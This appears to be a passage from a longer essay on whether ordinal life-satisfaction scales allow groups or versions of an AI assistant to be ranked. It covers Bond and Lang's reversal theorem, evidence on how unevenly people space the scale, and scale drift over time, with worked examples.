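In the American General Social Survey, people say whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". As in the vignette model, Bond and Lang treat these answers as ranges of a continuous variable, here with two cutoffs. Two people who give the same answer may therefore differ a good deal in how happy they are.

Happiness is also ordinal in their account. The ranking of two groups' means stays the same under every order-preserving recoding only if, at every level of happiness, the share of people above that level is at least as large in the higher-ranked group as in the other. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

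Without further assumptions, answers in three categories can establish dominance only in extreme cases. To show that group A is happier than group B, Bond and Lang require all of the following:

- Nobody in group A answers "not too happy".
- Nobody in group B answers "very happy".
- The share of group A who answer "very happy" is at least as large as the share of group B who answer "pretty happy".

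The first two conditions are needed because the bottom category has no lower limit and the top one no upper limit. A few members of A who answer "not too happy" could be miserable enough to pull A's average below B's. The third condition is needed because A's "pretty happy" members could all be near the bottom of that range and B's all near the top.

Liu and Netzer (2023) state the condition for any number of categories in *Happy Times*. On the developer's 0–10 scale, it requires that no user of the better version answers 0 and no user of the other version answers 10. It also restricts the answers in between. Together, these requirements imply that the two averages differ by at least one full point, whereas the developer's versions differ by 0.05.

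### A worked reversal

Researchers usually get around this condition by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve, the normal distribution, in each group. They then estimate each group's mean from the shares of people giving each answer. An example from Bond and Lang shows why this doesn't solve the problem:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
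| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier, with more people in the top category and slightly fewer in the bottom one. To fit the curves, we can set the lower cutoff at 0 and the upper cutoff at 1, which only sets the units.

In group A, equal shares lie below 0 and above 1, so the mean is halfway between those cutoffs, at 0.50. On a bell curve, 20% of people are more than 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The lower cutoff is 0.50 below the mean, and this distance equals 0.84 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.59.

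In group B, the lower cutoff is 0.88 standard deviations below the mean and the upper cutoff is 0.58 above it. The cutoffs are 1 apart, which is 1.46 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.68 and the mean is 0.60. B has the higher mean but also the higher variance, 0.469 against 0.353.

Now recode everyone's happiness *u* as follows, where *c* is any positive number:

new value = −exp(−*cu*)

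Happier people still get higher values, and nobody's survey answer changes. But the recoding stretches the differences between unhappy people and squeezes those between happy people. It turns a bell curve into a left-skewed log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very unhappy people. If a group had mean *μ* and variance *σ*² before the recoding, its new mean is:

new mean = −exp(−*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2)

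A higher variance now lowers the mean, and the variance matters more as *c* grows. The two groups tie when the expressions in brackets are equal, which happens at:

*c* = 2(*μ*_B − *μ*_A) / (*σ*²_B − *σ*²_A) = 2 × 0.101 / 0.1157 ≈ 1.75

| Coding | Mean of A | Mean of B | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Left-skewed, *c* = 1 | −0.72 | −0.69 | B |
| Left-skewed, *c* = 1.75 | −0.72 | −0.72 | Tie |
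| Left-skewed, *c* = 2 | −0.75 | −0.77 | A |

Bond and Lang judge such recodings by comparing them with American incomes. About 74% of people earn less than the average income because a few very high earners pull it up. If happiness were equally skewed in the other direction, about 26% of people would be below the average. At *c* = 1.75, the figures are 30% in group A and 28% in group B, so the reversal needs slightly less skew than incomes have.

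That comparison makes the recoding sound milder than it is. At *c* = 1.75, each step down the original scale counts for nearly six times as much as the step of the same size above it. Incomes are also skewed to the right, which is no particular reason to expect happiness to be skewed to the left. Bond and Lang offer the comparison only as a reference point.

### The theorem

The example works because the two variances differ. Bond and Lang proved a more general result. Suppose that under some coding, both groups' happiness follows the same standard kind of distribution, differing only in its centre *m* and spread *s*. If the spreads differ, some other order-preserving coding reverses the ranking of the means.

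The theorem assumes that happiness is continuous and that everyone uses the same cutoffs. It also assumes that the distribution has no upper or lower limit and that the share of people below any level *u* depends only on (*u* − *m*)/*s*. The normal and logistic distributions, the two common choices, meet both of these conditions.

The proof finds the level at which the same share of each group lies below:

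*u*\* = (*m*₂*s*₁ − *m*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

Whenever the spreads differ, *u*\* is finite. The group with the larger share of people below a given level changes at *u*\*, so neither distribution lies wholly above the other. Stretching the scale far enough on the side of *u*\* that favours the group with the lower mean will give that group the higher mean.

In the example, *u*\* is −0.16, and about 13% of each group lies below it. Further down, B has more people than A. If we multiply all distances below −0.16 by 18 and leave everything else unchanged, the means tie, and any larger factor puts A ahead. Everyone affected answered "not too happy", so the survey cannot detect the change.

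This kind of reversal is impossible only if the two groups' spreads are exactly equal, and no test can show that they are. Bond and Lang calculate that, in the example, just under 500 people per group would be enough to reject equality at the 5% level.

### Nine findings put to the test

Bond and Lang reanalysed nine well-known findings from happiness research. None met the strict condition, and Bond and Lang rejected equal variances between the groups wherever they could test for them. They then looked for the log-normal recoding that would reverse each finding. Some reversals need the left-skewed recoding from the example, while others need its right-skewed counterpart, exp(*cu*), which stretches the differences between happy people instead.

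The table covers seven of the nine. The size of *c* depends on each survey's units, so the last column gives the value of *c* that would make happiness about as skewed, in either direction, as US incomes.

| Finding, assuming normal distributions | *c* at which it reverses | *c* matching US incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Americans were less happy in richer years | 0.68, left-skewed | 2.1 |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | 4.7, left-skewed | 2.1 |
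| Families who moved to less poor areas were happier | 1.33, right-skewed | 1.6 |
| A point of unemployment hurts more than a point of inflation | 0.375, right-skewed | 1.1 |
| Married men are happier than never-married men | 0.32, right-skewed | 0.5 |
| Married women are happier than never-married women | 2.69, left-skewed | 0.5 |
| Men living with children are less happy than other married men | 0.74, left-skewed | 0.5 |
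| Women living with children are less happy than other married women | 0.64, left-skewed | 0.5 |
| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | 1.41, right-skewed | 0.5 |

The first row is the American case of the Easterlin paradox. The economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people in a country are happier than poorer people at any given time, but that people don't become happier as the country grows richer. A mild left-skewed recoding turns the negative relation between happiness and national income positive, but the positive relation becomes statistically significant at the 5% level only at *c* = 2.25, slightly more skew than incomes have.

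The finding about families who moved is the closest to the developer's test because it comes from a randomized experiment. Moving to Opportunity offered some American families in public housing a voucher they could use only in areas with little poverty. Years later, 17% of families who had moved with the voucher were "not too happy", compared with 29% of similar families in the control group. About as many were "very happy" in both groups, 26% of those who moved and 24% of the control group. The estimated happiness of the control group was more spread out, so a recoding that stretches the top of the distribution puts that group ahead. Bond and Lang suggest that most families gained from moving, while a few very happy ones lost social ties they couldn't replace.

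Earlier researchers had found that happiness falls until middle age and then rises again. Among men, this pattern holds in most of the twelve European countries studied if happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, but recodings about as skewed as US wealth change it in several of them. In Denmark, happiness rises steadily with age under the right-skewed recoding and falls steadily under the left-skewed one. In Spain, France, Ireland and Portugal, the pattern hardly changes.

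Country rankings change most when the assumed distribution of happiness changes. Bond and Lang ranked 59 countries using surveys from 2010 to 2014. If happiness is as right-skewed as US wealth, Nigeria comes first and Ghana second. If it is equally skewed to the left, Nigeria comes last and Ghana third from last, while Qatar comes first. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.19. Some positions are stable, though. Uzbekistan is always in the top eight and Iraq is always in the bottom ten.

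Recodings no more skewed than US wealth reverse or weaken nearly all of the nine findings. Bond and Lang name two exceptions, the lower happiness of disabled people and the higher happiness of married women. The decline in women's relative happiness is a partial exception. It loses statistical significance at *c* = 0.35 but reverses only under extreme skew.

All of this assumes a common reporting function, which the researchers tested wherever a question had at least four categories. With the first two cutoffs fixed at 0 and 1, any higher cutoffs should come out the same for every group. They differed in all six comparisons, which covered age, country, year, marriage, children and disability. Disabled people, for example, seemed to need less satisfaction than others to choose the top category. But the test also assumes a normal or log-normal distribution, so a failure could mean that this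 assumption is wrong. In surveys this large, even small differences in cutoffs can make the test fail.

### Medians and cutoffs

A recoding that keeps everyone in order can't change who is in the middle. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, therefore recommend comparing medians instead of means. In the worked example, the fitted medians are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. After the recoding with *c* = 2, they become −0.37 and −0.30, so B's median is still higher.

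In a 2019 draft, Chen and colleagues point out that the nine findings still hold if we read them as statements about medians. The mean and median of a bell curve are the same number, so the original estimates don't change. They also re-estimated the Easterlin paradox for the United States with a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, and the paradox remained.

The median solves the problem of units, but it doesn't show where people are within a category. In the example, the median person in both groups answered "pretty happy", and only the assumption of a bell curve puts B's median higher. If most of A's "pretty happy" people were near the top of that range and most of B's near the bottom, the ranking of the medians would reverse. The median also isn't affected by how badly off the people far below it are. It would often be useless to the developer, because two versions whose means differ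 by 0.05 will usually have the same median answer.

Bloem and Oswald (2021) propose a simpler check in *The Analysis of Human Feelings*. They split the answers at the median into high and low, then compare the share of people with high answers, counting the median answer first as high and then as low. These shares don't depend on the numbers assigned to the answers. In a randomized trial of cash transfers in Kenya, the payments raised happiness by 0.17 standard deviations on the original coding, and by 0.12 and 0.16 on the two splits. The links between wellbeing and income, marriage and age in large American surveys also remained with this method.

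Group B in the worked example passes this check too. The upper group contains 81% of B and 80% of A if we count "pretty happy" as high, and 28% of B and 20% of A if we count it as low. With only three answers, these are the only possible splits, so B has the higher mean whatever increasing numbers we assign to the answers. Bond and Lang's reversal depends entirely on differences between people who gave the same answer.

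In their reply *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), Maarten Vendrik and Caspar Kaiser, one of the evaluators of the calibration research, show that renumbering the answers can reverse a result only if the effect has different signs in different parts of the distribution. The Easterlin paradox meets this condition. As American incomes grew, the share of "very happy" people fell, but so did the share of "not too happy" people. The decline in average happiness disappears if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is at least 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Yet no numbering of the three answers makes the relation with income significantly positive, even at the 10% level.

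Bond and Lang could get a significant positive relation because they also let happiness vary within each category. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals highly speculative when renumbering the answers can't produce them. One of Bond and Lang's examples supports this criticism. In both groups, 55% are "not too happy", but 20% of group A and 15% of group B are "very happy". Any numbering that keeps the answers in order puts A ahead. Fitted bell curves put B ahead, with a mean of −0.14 against −0.18 for A. This happens because a curve can fit A's extra "very happy" people only by becoming wider, which also moves many of A's unhappy people further down. The survey gives no evidence that A's unhappy people are unhappier than B's.

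Kaiser and Vendrik also tested standard results in a large German survey and found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost every variable. They argue that respondents space their answers roughly evenly, which would rule out the more extreme recodings.

A finer scale leaves less room for differences between people who give the same answer. Two people who both answer 7 out of 10 probably differ less than two people who are both "pretty happy". Bond and Lang accept that when one group's answers dominate the other's on a scale with many categories, it is less plausible that a still finer scale would reverse the ranking. The developer's eleven categories are therefore better than three, but they still set no limit on how low wellbeing can be among people who answer 0, or how high among people who answer 10.

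### Using response times

Researchers can also learn about differences within a category by recording how long people take to answer. Someone who is very happy can quickly choose "happy" over "unhappy", while someone close to the cutoff has to think. If this holds, the fast "happy" answers come from the happiest people and the fast "unhappy" answers from the unhappiest.

Liu and Netzer turned this idea into a test for questions with two answers. Group A is happier than group B under every coding that the answers and response times allow if, for every time limit, the share of people who answered "happy" within that limit is at least as large in A as in B, and the share who answered "unhappy" within it is no larger. If group A really dominates group B, the data will pass this test, apart from sampling error.

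An online survey of about 8,000 people tested the underlying assumption. Each question had a follow-up with more precise options, such as "very happy" or "moderately happy". People who chose the more extreme option had answered the first question faster on average, and 25 of the 28 comparisons were significant at the 1% level.

Liu and Netzer's test could rank groups by average satisfaction with work and with social life in every comparison they made. For overall happiness, it worked in only some comparisons. It never worked with three answer options, because a quick "neither happy nor unhappy" doesn't show which side of the middle a person is on. In the published version, they conclude that the evidence rejects the conventional assumptions in some cases but is broadly consistent with the direction of conventional results.

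This is the most promising reply because it relies on new evidence instead of the extra assumptions that other replies need. An AI company can easily record response times, but it would have to ask a yes-or-no question alongside the 0–10 scale. The basic version of the method also assumes that equally happy people in both groups answer equally fast. Liu and Netzer show that the method tolerates some random differences in speed, and they adjusted for each person's general speed using the time that person took to answer a question about marital status.

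### Ruling out some distributions

Researchers could also agree on which distributions of happiness are plausible. Bond and Lang suggest the "Tolstoy assumption" that unhappiness varies much more than happiness, which would exclude the right-skewed recodings. The findings that people benefit from moving to a less poor area and that married men are happier than single men would then hold. The Easterlin paradox and the finding that people with children are less happy would remain in doubt, because left-skewed recodings reverse them.

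No single log-normal recoding of this kind can reverse every row of the table, since some reversals need left skew and others right skew. A critic who wants to reject both the Easterlin paradox and the benefits of moving therefore has to make different assumptions about happiness in the two cases. The calculations also assume that a given recoding applies equally to every group, which would remain a difficulty even if the direction of skew were agreed. Bond and Lang consider this a strong assumption, nearly equivalent to assuming a common reporting function.

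They also considered choosing the coding that best predicts some other outcome, such as suicide. But the ranking might then depend on which outcome researchers chose, and if that outcome is what matters, they could measure it directly. For example, Moving to Opportunity reduced diabetes among adults and mental health problems among girls, and those findings don't depend on how happiness is coded.

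Even if people fully agreed on how happiness is distributed, they could still disagree about which group a policymaker should favour. A left-skewed recoding affects the ranking in the same way as giving more weight to the unhappiest people. Two developers could agree that satisfaction follows a bell curve under both versions and still choose different versions, because one cares more about users who are doing badly.

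### How easily the developer's result could reverse

Even in a randomized test, one version can change how much satisfaction varies between people. If version B instead raises everyone's satisfaction by 0.05 points compared with version A, the whole distribution shifts up, so no recoding can reverse the result.

The ranking is easier to reverse in the earlier case where half the users gain 0.30 points and the other half lose 0.20. If satisfaction under A follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the losers are the less satisfied half, B increases the standard deviation to about 2.2. A left-skewed recoding with *c* of only 0.12 then eliminates B's lead. Under that recoding, each step counts about 12% more than the one above it, so the step from 0 to 1 counts nearly three times as much as the step from 9 to 10. This is far milder than the recoding in the worked example, where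 each step counted almost six times as much as the one above.

If the losers were the more satisfied half, a left-skewed recoding would increase B's lead, and only a right-skewed one could reverse it. The developer can look for these patterns by comparing A's and B's shares of users at or above each score from 1 to 10. If B is ahead at every score, no recoding will put A ahead. If B has more users at 8 and above but also more at 3 and below, its lead depends on how much a point at the bottom of the scale is worth compared with a point at the top.

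## How uneven the steps of the scale are, and what that does to trade-offs

Recoding the scale so that each step counted 12% more than the one above it eliminated version B's lead. Bond and Lang proved that such recodings exist, but the developer also needs to know whether people space the steps that unevenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured the spacing and checked which published findings depend on it. They added new data in a June 2026 revision, which changed some of their results.

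### How people space the steps

Kaiser and Lepinteur express unevenness as a single number, the cost of a recoding. On a 0–10 scale, with each of the ten steps written as a multiple of the average step, their formula comes to:

cost = standard deviation of the ten steps / 3

The standard deviation reaches its maximum of 3 when one step covers the whole scale and the other nine have no size. The cost therefore ranges from 0, for even steps, to 1. If each step below 5 counts 1.5 and each step above 5 counts 0.5, every step is half a unit from the average, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the cost is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The recoding that eliminated B's lead has a cost of about 0.11.

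In April 2026, 1,127 people in the US and UK answered the developer's own question about how satisfied they were with their lives nowadays. Each then saw a line with a slider for every possible answer, and moved the sliders until the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random places, so someone who left them alone would appear to use very uneven steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur corrected for people who moved them only part of the way. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average unevenness score was 0.174. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be even, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5.

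Other methods gave similar figures. In one, the researchers told a randomly chosen group to treat the scale as even and compared their answers with those of people not given this instruction. The difference implied a cost of 0.12. Comparing people's 0–10 ratings of their own height and weight with the real measurements gave costs between 0.14 and 0.24. Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that people use the scale only mildly unevenly, and they treat costs of 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range.

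"Mildly" understates the unevenness, since at a cost of 0.17 the lower steps can count three times as much as the upper ones. But people's scales are uneven in different ways, and age, education and other characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation in cost. If one user has wide steps at the bottom and another has wide steps at the top, their average spacing is more even than either person's.

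Nobody knows which steps are wider. In the 2025 version of the paper, answers from the group told to use even steps implied that the steps at the bottom of the ordinary scale are slightly wider, but the height ratings suggested that the steps at the top are wider. The developer therefore has a rough idea of how uneven the scale is but can't correct for it. The sliders also had the same two ends for everyone, so they couldn't show whether a point is worth the same for Cora as for Dan.

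### Reasons to expect roughly even steps

The height ratings follow an older experiment. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, wanted to know why reported happiness rises more and more slowly as income grows. Extra money may do less for richer people, or people may be reluctant to mark themselves near the top of a scale, so that their reports level off while their happiness keeps rising. Happiness data alone can't separate these explanations, so Oswald studied height, which he could measure. He asked 219 students at Warwick University to mark how tall they felt relative to their gender on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then measured them.

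The correlation between people's marks and their real heights was about 0.8 for men and 0.85 for women, and within each sex a straight line fitted the data well. This is good evidence that people can use a scale with roughly even steps, but weaker evidence that they all use the same scale. Men placed themselves about a point higher than women on average (6.0 against 4.9 out of 10), although the question had asked them to compare themselves with their own gender. Height is also an easy case, because most people already know theirs in centimetres or feet and can convert that number into a mark on a line, whereas nobody starts with a number for their satisfaction. Oswald himself said it remained to be seen whether the result would hold for anything else.

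Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether satisfaction scores predict what people do later. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital by the following year. Lower scores went with a higher chance of each event. The relationship was close to a straight line, and allowing it to curve improved the predictions very little. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score also predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, such as income, employment and education.

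So the scores contain real information. But a straight line between scores and resignations shows that the steps are even only if the chance of resigning rises at a steady rate with real dissatisfaction. If that chance climbs steeply once people are miserable, the same straight line would mean that the steps at the bottom of the scale are narrower than the rest. Kaiser and Oswald also acknowledge that their lines bend somewhat and that they have no data from poorer countries. And job satisfaction is narrower than life satisfaction, which has no single action that follows from it.

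There is also a theoretical argument that people will settle on even steps and the same two ends. It combines the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation cooperate to be understood with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points. Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. A survey respondent likewise can't ask the others what they mean by 7, so she picks the reading she expects them to pick. Even steps are the obvious choice, because there are countless ways to make steps uneven and no reason for strangers to choose the same one. For the ends of the scale, the obvious choice is the worst and best that people actually experience.

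The slider results fit the first half of this argument fairly well, since a third of respondents chose even steps and most of the others came close. The second half is harder to defend. If people used the same endpoints, their stretchers would all be near 1, but Benjamin and colleagues found large differences. Some people may be comparing themselves with the best time of their own lives, or with others their age. People can follow a convention without reasoning it out, but they still need some way to learn it, and nobody corrects a respondent who uses 7 in an unusual way.

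### Which published findings survive

To see how much uneven steps matter in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to reproduce every study of individual life satisfaction or happiness published in the top 30 economics journals between January 2010 and May 2025. They obtained the data for 73 papers, which contained 28,522 estimates. For each estimate, they searched for the least uneven recoding that would reverse its sign, such as by making a positive link with wellbeing negative.

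About 60% of the estimates can be reversed if any order-preserving recoding is allowed, and about 25% if the recoding has to be plausible. (The 2025 version, which covered 72 papers and set the limit at 0.15, put the plausible share at about 20%.) Four fifths of these estimates are for background variables that the papers never printed, and many were already close to zero. The 2025 version counted 3,163 estimates that the papers discussed and based their conclusions on. Plausible recodings reversed almost none of the estimates of this kind that were significant at the 5% level. The calculation is also a worst case, because it counts an estimate as reversible if even one recoding within the limit reverses it.

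Findings from natural experiments and randomized trials held up better than correlations with personal characteristics, even when the two were equally significant. Very low p-values were the best sign of a robust result. About 85% of estimates with p between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under some plausible recoding, while 95% of those with p below 0.001 stayed significant at the 5% level under every possible recoding. The developer's lead of 0.05, with 25,000 answers per version, has a p-value of about 0.005, which lies between these two groups.

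The low rate of reversals in published research is little reassurance to the developer, though. Among equally significant estimates, those from larger samples were slightly easier to reverse, probably because a large sample can make a very small effect significant. The difference between one version of an AI assistant and the next is a twentieth of a point, much smaller than the effect of unemployment on satisfaction. The recoding that eliminated B's lead would eliminate it no matter how many people answered.

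### Checking every cut of the scale

The developer can test its own result by comparing the shares of users at or above each score, rather than relying on averages from other studies. Under Kaiser and Vendrik's condition, some recoding of the answers can reverse the effect if and only if the effect on these shares differs in sign from one score to another.

The reason is simple arithmetic. A user who answers 7 has reached seven of the ten scores from 1 to 10, so adding up the shares of users who reached each score gives the mean. Recoding the scale multiplies each share by the size of the step that leads to that score:

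recoded lead = sum over all cuts of (step size × lead at that cut)

Suppose the developer tests two new versions, B and C, against A. Both raise the mean from 7.10 to 7.15. The leads are in percentage points.

| Score of at least | Share of A's users | B's lead over A | C's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 96% | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 93% | +0.5 | −0.7 |
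| 5 | 89% | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 80% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 68% | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| 8 | 49% | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| 9 | 26% | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| 10 | 12% | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Total | 710% | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Version B passes. All ten of its leads are positive, so their sum stays positive whatever the step sizes. Version C fails because it has more users than A with high scores but also more with scores of 4 or below. Its leads add up to −3.0 over the first five cuts and +8.0 over the last five. If each of the lower five steps counts 1.5 and each of the upper five counts 0.5, the total is −4.5 + 4.0 = −0.5, and A is ahead. That recoding has an unevenness of 0.17, about the average in the slider experiment, and the least uneven recoding that produces a tie has only 0.14. An ordinary comparison of means would treat B and C as equally good.

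Passing is harder to establish than the table suggests. With 25,000 answers per version, only four of B's ten leads would be statistically significant on their own, so a small loss at the very bottom or top could go unnoticed. The condition also assumes that everyone spaces the steps the same way, and it doesn't account for differences between people who give the same answer. Bond and Lang's reversals often relied on such differences. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked them by asking people to place themselves more exactly within the answer they had chosen. The finer answers gave nearly the same estimates for income, unemployment and other standard variables, so these differences seem to be a minor problem on an eleven-point scale.

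### Why trade-offs are less certain than signs

In Kaiser and Lepinteur's analysis of 1.2 million American answers to a 0–10 question, unemployed people were worse off under every possible recoding, and no recoding could make the link with income negative. But the extra income needed to make up for being unemployed, if both links are read as causal, depended heavily on the recoding. With even steps, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. With recodings that departed from even steps by up to 0.20, the answer ranged from $186,000 to $312,000. If every order-preserving recoding is allowed, it starts at about $80,000 and has no practical upper limit.

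Across nine studies that included both variables, the drop in wellbeing associated with unemployment averaged two to five times the gain from one unit of log income, depending on which plausible recoding was used. One unit of log income means multiplying income by about 2.7, so income would have to rise about sevenfold to compensate for unemployment at a ratio of two, and nearly 150-fold at a ratio of five. When implausible recodings are included, the average ratio ranged from one to ten. The 2025 version found this tenfold variation even among plausible recodings, so the revision is more reassuring. In that version, ratios were least stable in studies that followed the same people over time, which otherwise give better evidence about causes than comparisons between different people.

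Oswald argued in a footnote that trade-offs don't depend on the reporting function, which is true for small changes to one person's life. If she is at 6, the width of the scale at that point stretches or shrinks the effects of a pay rise and a longer commute by the same factor, which cancels when we divide one effect by the other. But a survey estimate averages over people at different points on the scale. If unemployment mostly pushes people down from 4 to 3 and income mostly lifts people from 6 to 7, widening the lower steps enlarges the effect of unemployment but not that of income, so the ratio changes.

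### What an optimizer has to compare

Knowing the sign of each update's effect is not enough if the developer has two updates and can release only one. Suppose update D moves 4% of users from 2 to 3, update E moves 5% of users from 8 to 9, and neither changes anyone else's answer. Both beat the current assistant at every cut where they make a difference, so the developer can safely conclude that each helped.

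E raises the mean by 0.05 and D raises it by 0.04. But if each lower step counts as 1.5 and each upper step as 0.5, D gains 0.06 and E only 0.025. E is better only if a step from 8 to 9 is worth more than four fifths of a step from 2 to 3. The developer therefore needs to know this ratio to choose between the two improvements, and the evidence leaves such ratios uncertain.

An optimizer makes such comparisons constantly, because maximizing a mean requires ranking all the available versions. It will also tend to use up the changes that help users at all levels of satisfaction. After that, many remaining options will resemble version C, with gains in one part of the scale and losses in another.

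Repeatedly selecting updates that raise the mean rating favours the steps that take the least real improvement, much as it favours users whose ratings move more for the same change in wellbeing. If moving from 7 to 8 takes less real improvement than any other step, updates that move people from 7 to 8 will be the easiest way to raise the mean.

Uneven steps matter more when updates harm some users. If no step is more than three times as wide as another, and every available update helps some users without harming any, the update with the highest mean still provides at least a third of the benefit of the best one. That guarantee no longer holds once updates also harm people. Version C raised the mean by as much as B did, but with steps no more uneven than those people reported on the sliders, it left users worse off on average than A. The evidence on spacing is therefore good support for the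 claim that a version like B helped, but much weaker support for an instruction to maximize the mean.

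## Whether a person's own scale stays fixed over time

A developer who tracks each user separately doesn't have to know how one user's points compare with another's. A user who answers 6 in January and 8 in April has presumably become more satisfied. The developer could count the users who improved and those who got worse under each version of the AI, and keep the version with the better balance. This works only if an 8 in April means what an 8 would have meant to the same user in January.

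### What comparing people with themselves removes

Economists who follow the same people for years often subtract each person's average answer from all of her answers, or look only at changes between surveys. In the shifter and stretcher model, if neither number changes, this leaves:

change in report = β × change in wellbeing + change in error

The shifter has dropped out, so a generous scorer no longer looks happier than a strict one. But the stretcher, β, remains, so the same improvement adds 15 points to Cora's report and 5 to Dan's. The developer can therefore count improvements but can't add up their sizes.

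If the person's scale also moves between the surveys, the formula, leaving out errors, becomes:

change in report = change in shifter + old β × change in wellbeing + change in β × (new wellbeing − 60)

Suppose Dan's wellbeing rises from 70 to 80 while his shifter falls from −5 to −12. With a stretcher of 0.5, his report falls from 60 to 58 even though he is better off. A change of that size in the shifter would not be unusual, since Benjamin and colleagues found that shifters change a good deal within weeks. Random changes average out over many users, but the average will mislead the developer if people become stricter because their lives have improved.

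### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose a user called Iris rates her life 6. The assistant helps her find a better job, and a month later she answers 8. A year after that, she still has the job but answers 6 again.

Perhaps the pleasure wore off, which psychologists call adaptation. Or perhaps Iris is as satisfied as she was in the first month, but has met people with even better jobs and now demands more before she says 8. Economists call this rescaling or scale norming. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) explain that rising aspirations lower a person's satisfaction under adaptation, but under rescaling change only the number she picks to express it.

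The developer might try to settle the matter by asking Iris to rate her life as it was before the new job, using the scale as she understands it now. Suppose she says 4.

| | Before the job | One month in | A year later | Old life, as she rates it a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris's answers | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Her satisfaction on the original scale, if the gain faded | 6 | 8 | 6 | |
| Her satisfaction on the original scale, if the scale moved up by 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | |

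A changed scale would explain her 4. If every number now requires two points more satisfaction, an old 6 becomes a 4 and an old 8 becomes a 6. Richard Easterlin, who discovered the paradox about income and happiness, instead explained such answers by adaptation. In his account, Iris remembers her old job rather than how she felt about it, and she says 4 because the job falls short of her present aspirations. Prati and Senik accept that both explanations fit the data and that no study has definitively separated them.

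The developer wants to know whether the assistant gave Iris a few good months or a lasting benefit that her score no longer shows.

### What people remember

*Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports* (Kaiser, 2022) uses a British survey that followed the same people over time. Respondents rated their satisfaction and also said whether it had risen, fallen or stayed about the same since a year earlier. If a woman says she is more satisfied but gives the same number as last year, she may be rating herself more strictly. Kaiser found that whatever raised satisfaction typically also made people stricter, and whatever lowered it made them more lenient. The effects were especially strong for unemployment and widowhood. Raw answers would therefore understate both gains and losses. But the changes in scale use were generally too small to alter the sign or statistical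 significance of his results.

Small changes can accumulate, though. Prati and Senik assembled American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people where they stood on the ladder now and where they had stood five years earlier. The average answer for the present was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, but people in 1964 placed their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92. Prati and Senik add 0.12 to that figure to allow for faulty memory, and attribute the remaining gap between 6.04 and 6.58 to a stricter scale.

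The correction depends on how the scale moved. If the bottom stayed fixed and the top rose, the scale stretched by a factor of 6.58/6.04, or 1.09, and the 1964 score of 6.81 equals 7.42 on the 1959 ladder. If the whole ladder moved up by the same amount, that score equals 7.35. If the scale only stretched, repeating the calculation for each five-year period puts Americans in 2004–08 at 17.2 on a ladder that originally ended at 10. If it only moved up, their satisfaction roughly doubled.

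On this account, the Easterlin paradox disappears because Americans became more satisfied as they grew richer but kept raising their standard for an 8. If adaptation is instead the whole explanation, the flat trend is accurate and economic growth brought no lasting gain in satisfaction. Prati and Senik consider both extremes implausible and expect the truth to lie between them, which still leaves a range from no increase to more than a doubling.

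Their results and Kaiser's are easier to reconcile when we take the length of time into account. In a French survey, Prati and Senik estimated that the scale stretched by an average of 1.9% a year between 2016 and 2023, or moved up by 0.12 points a year. At 1.9% a year, a scale would stretch to about two and a half times its original length in 49 years. Over a three-month test, a scale moving up at the estimated rate would shift by only 0.03 points. That is still more than half of the 0.05 points that separate version B from version A, so the developer shouldn't rely on users' scores before and after an update without a control group. Random assignment removes any drift that both groups share.

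### How far to trust memory

The American correction assumes that people misremember their past satisfaction by the same average amount however long ago it was. To measure that amount, Prati and Senik interviewed about 1,650 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that people's scales change little in that time. People remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported it. In similar data from South Africa, the gap was more than three times as large.

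Prati and Senik also asked 557 people in the UK to recall their income one and two years earlier, and the average error was about the same for both periods. This is weak support for applying a two-week figure to five years of life satisfaction, because people can look up their old income and a belief that life generally gets better is less likely to distort their memory of it. In the American data, what people reported and what they later remembered differ by about three quarters of a point per five-year step, and a memory bias that large would remove the whole correction. The corrected series still rises with a bias of 0.6, the largest that Prati and Senik tried, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the bias, which nobody has measured over five years.

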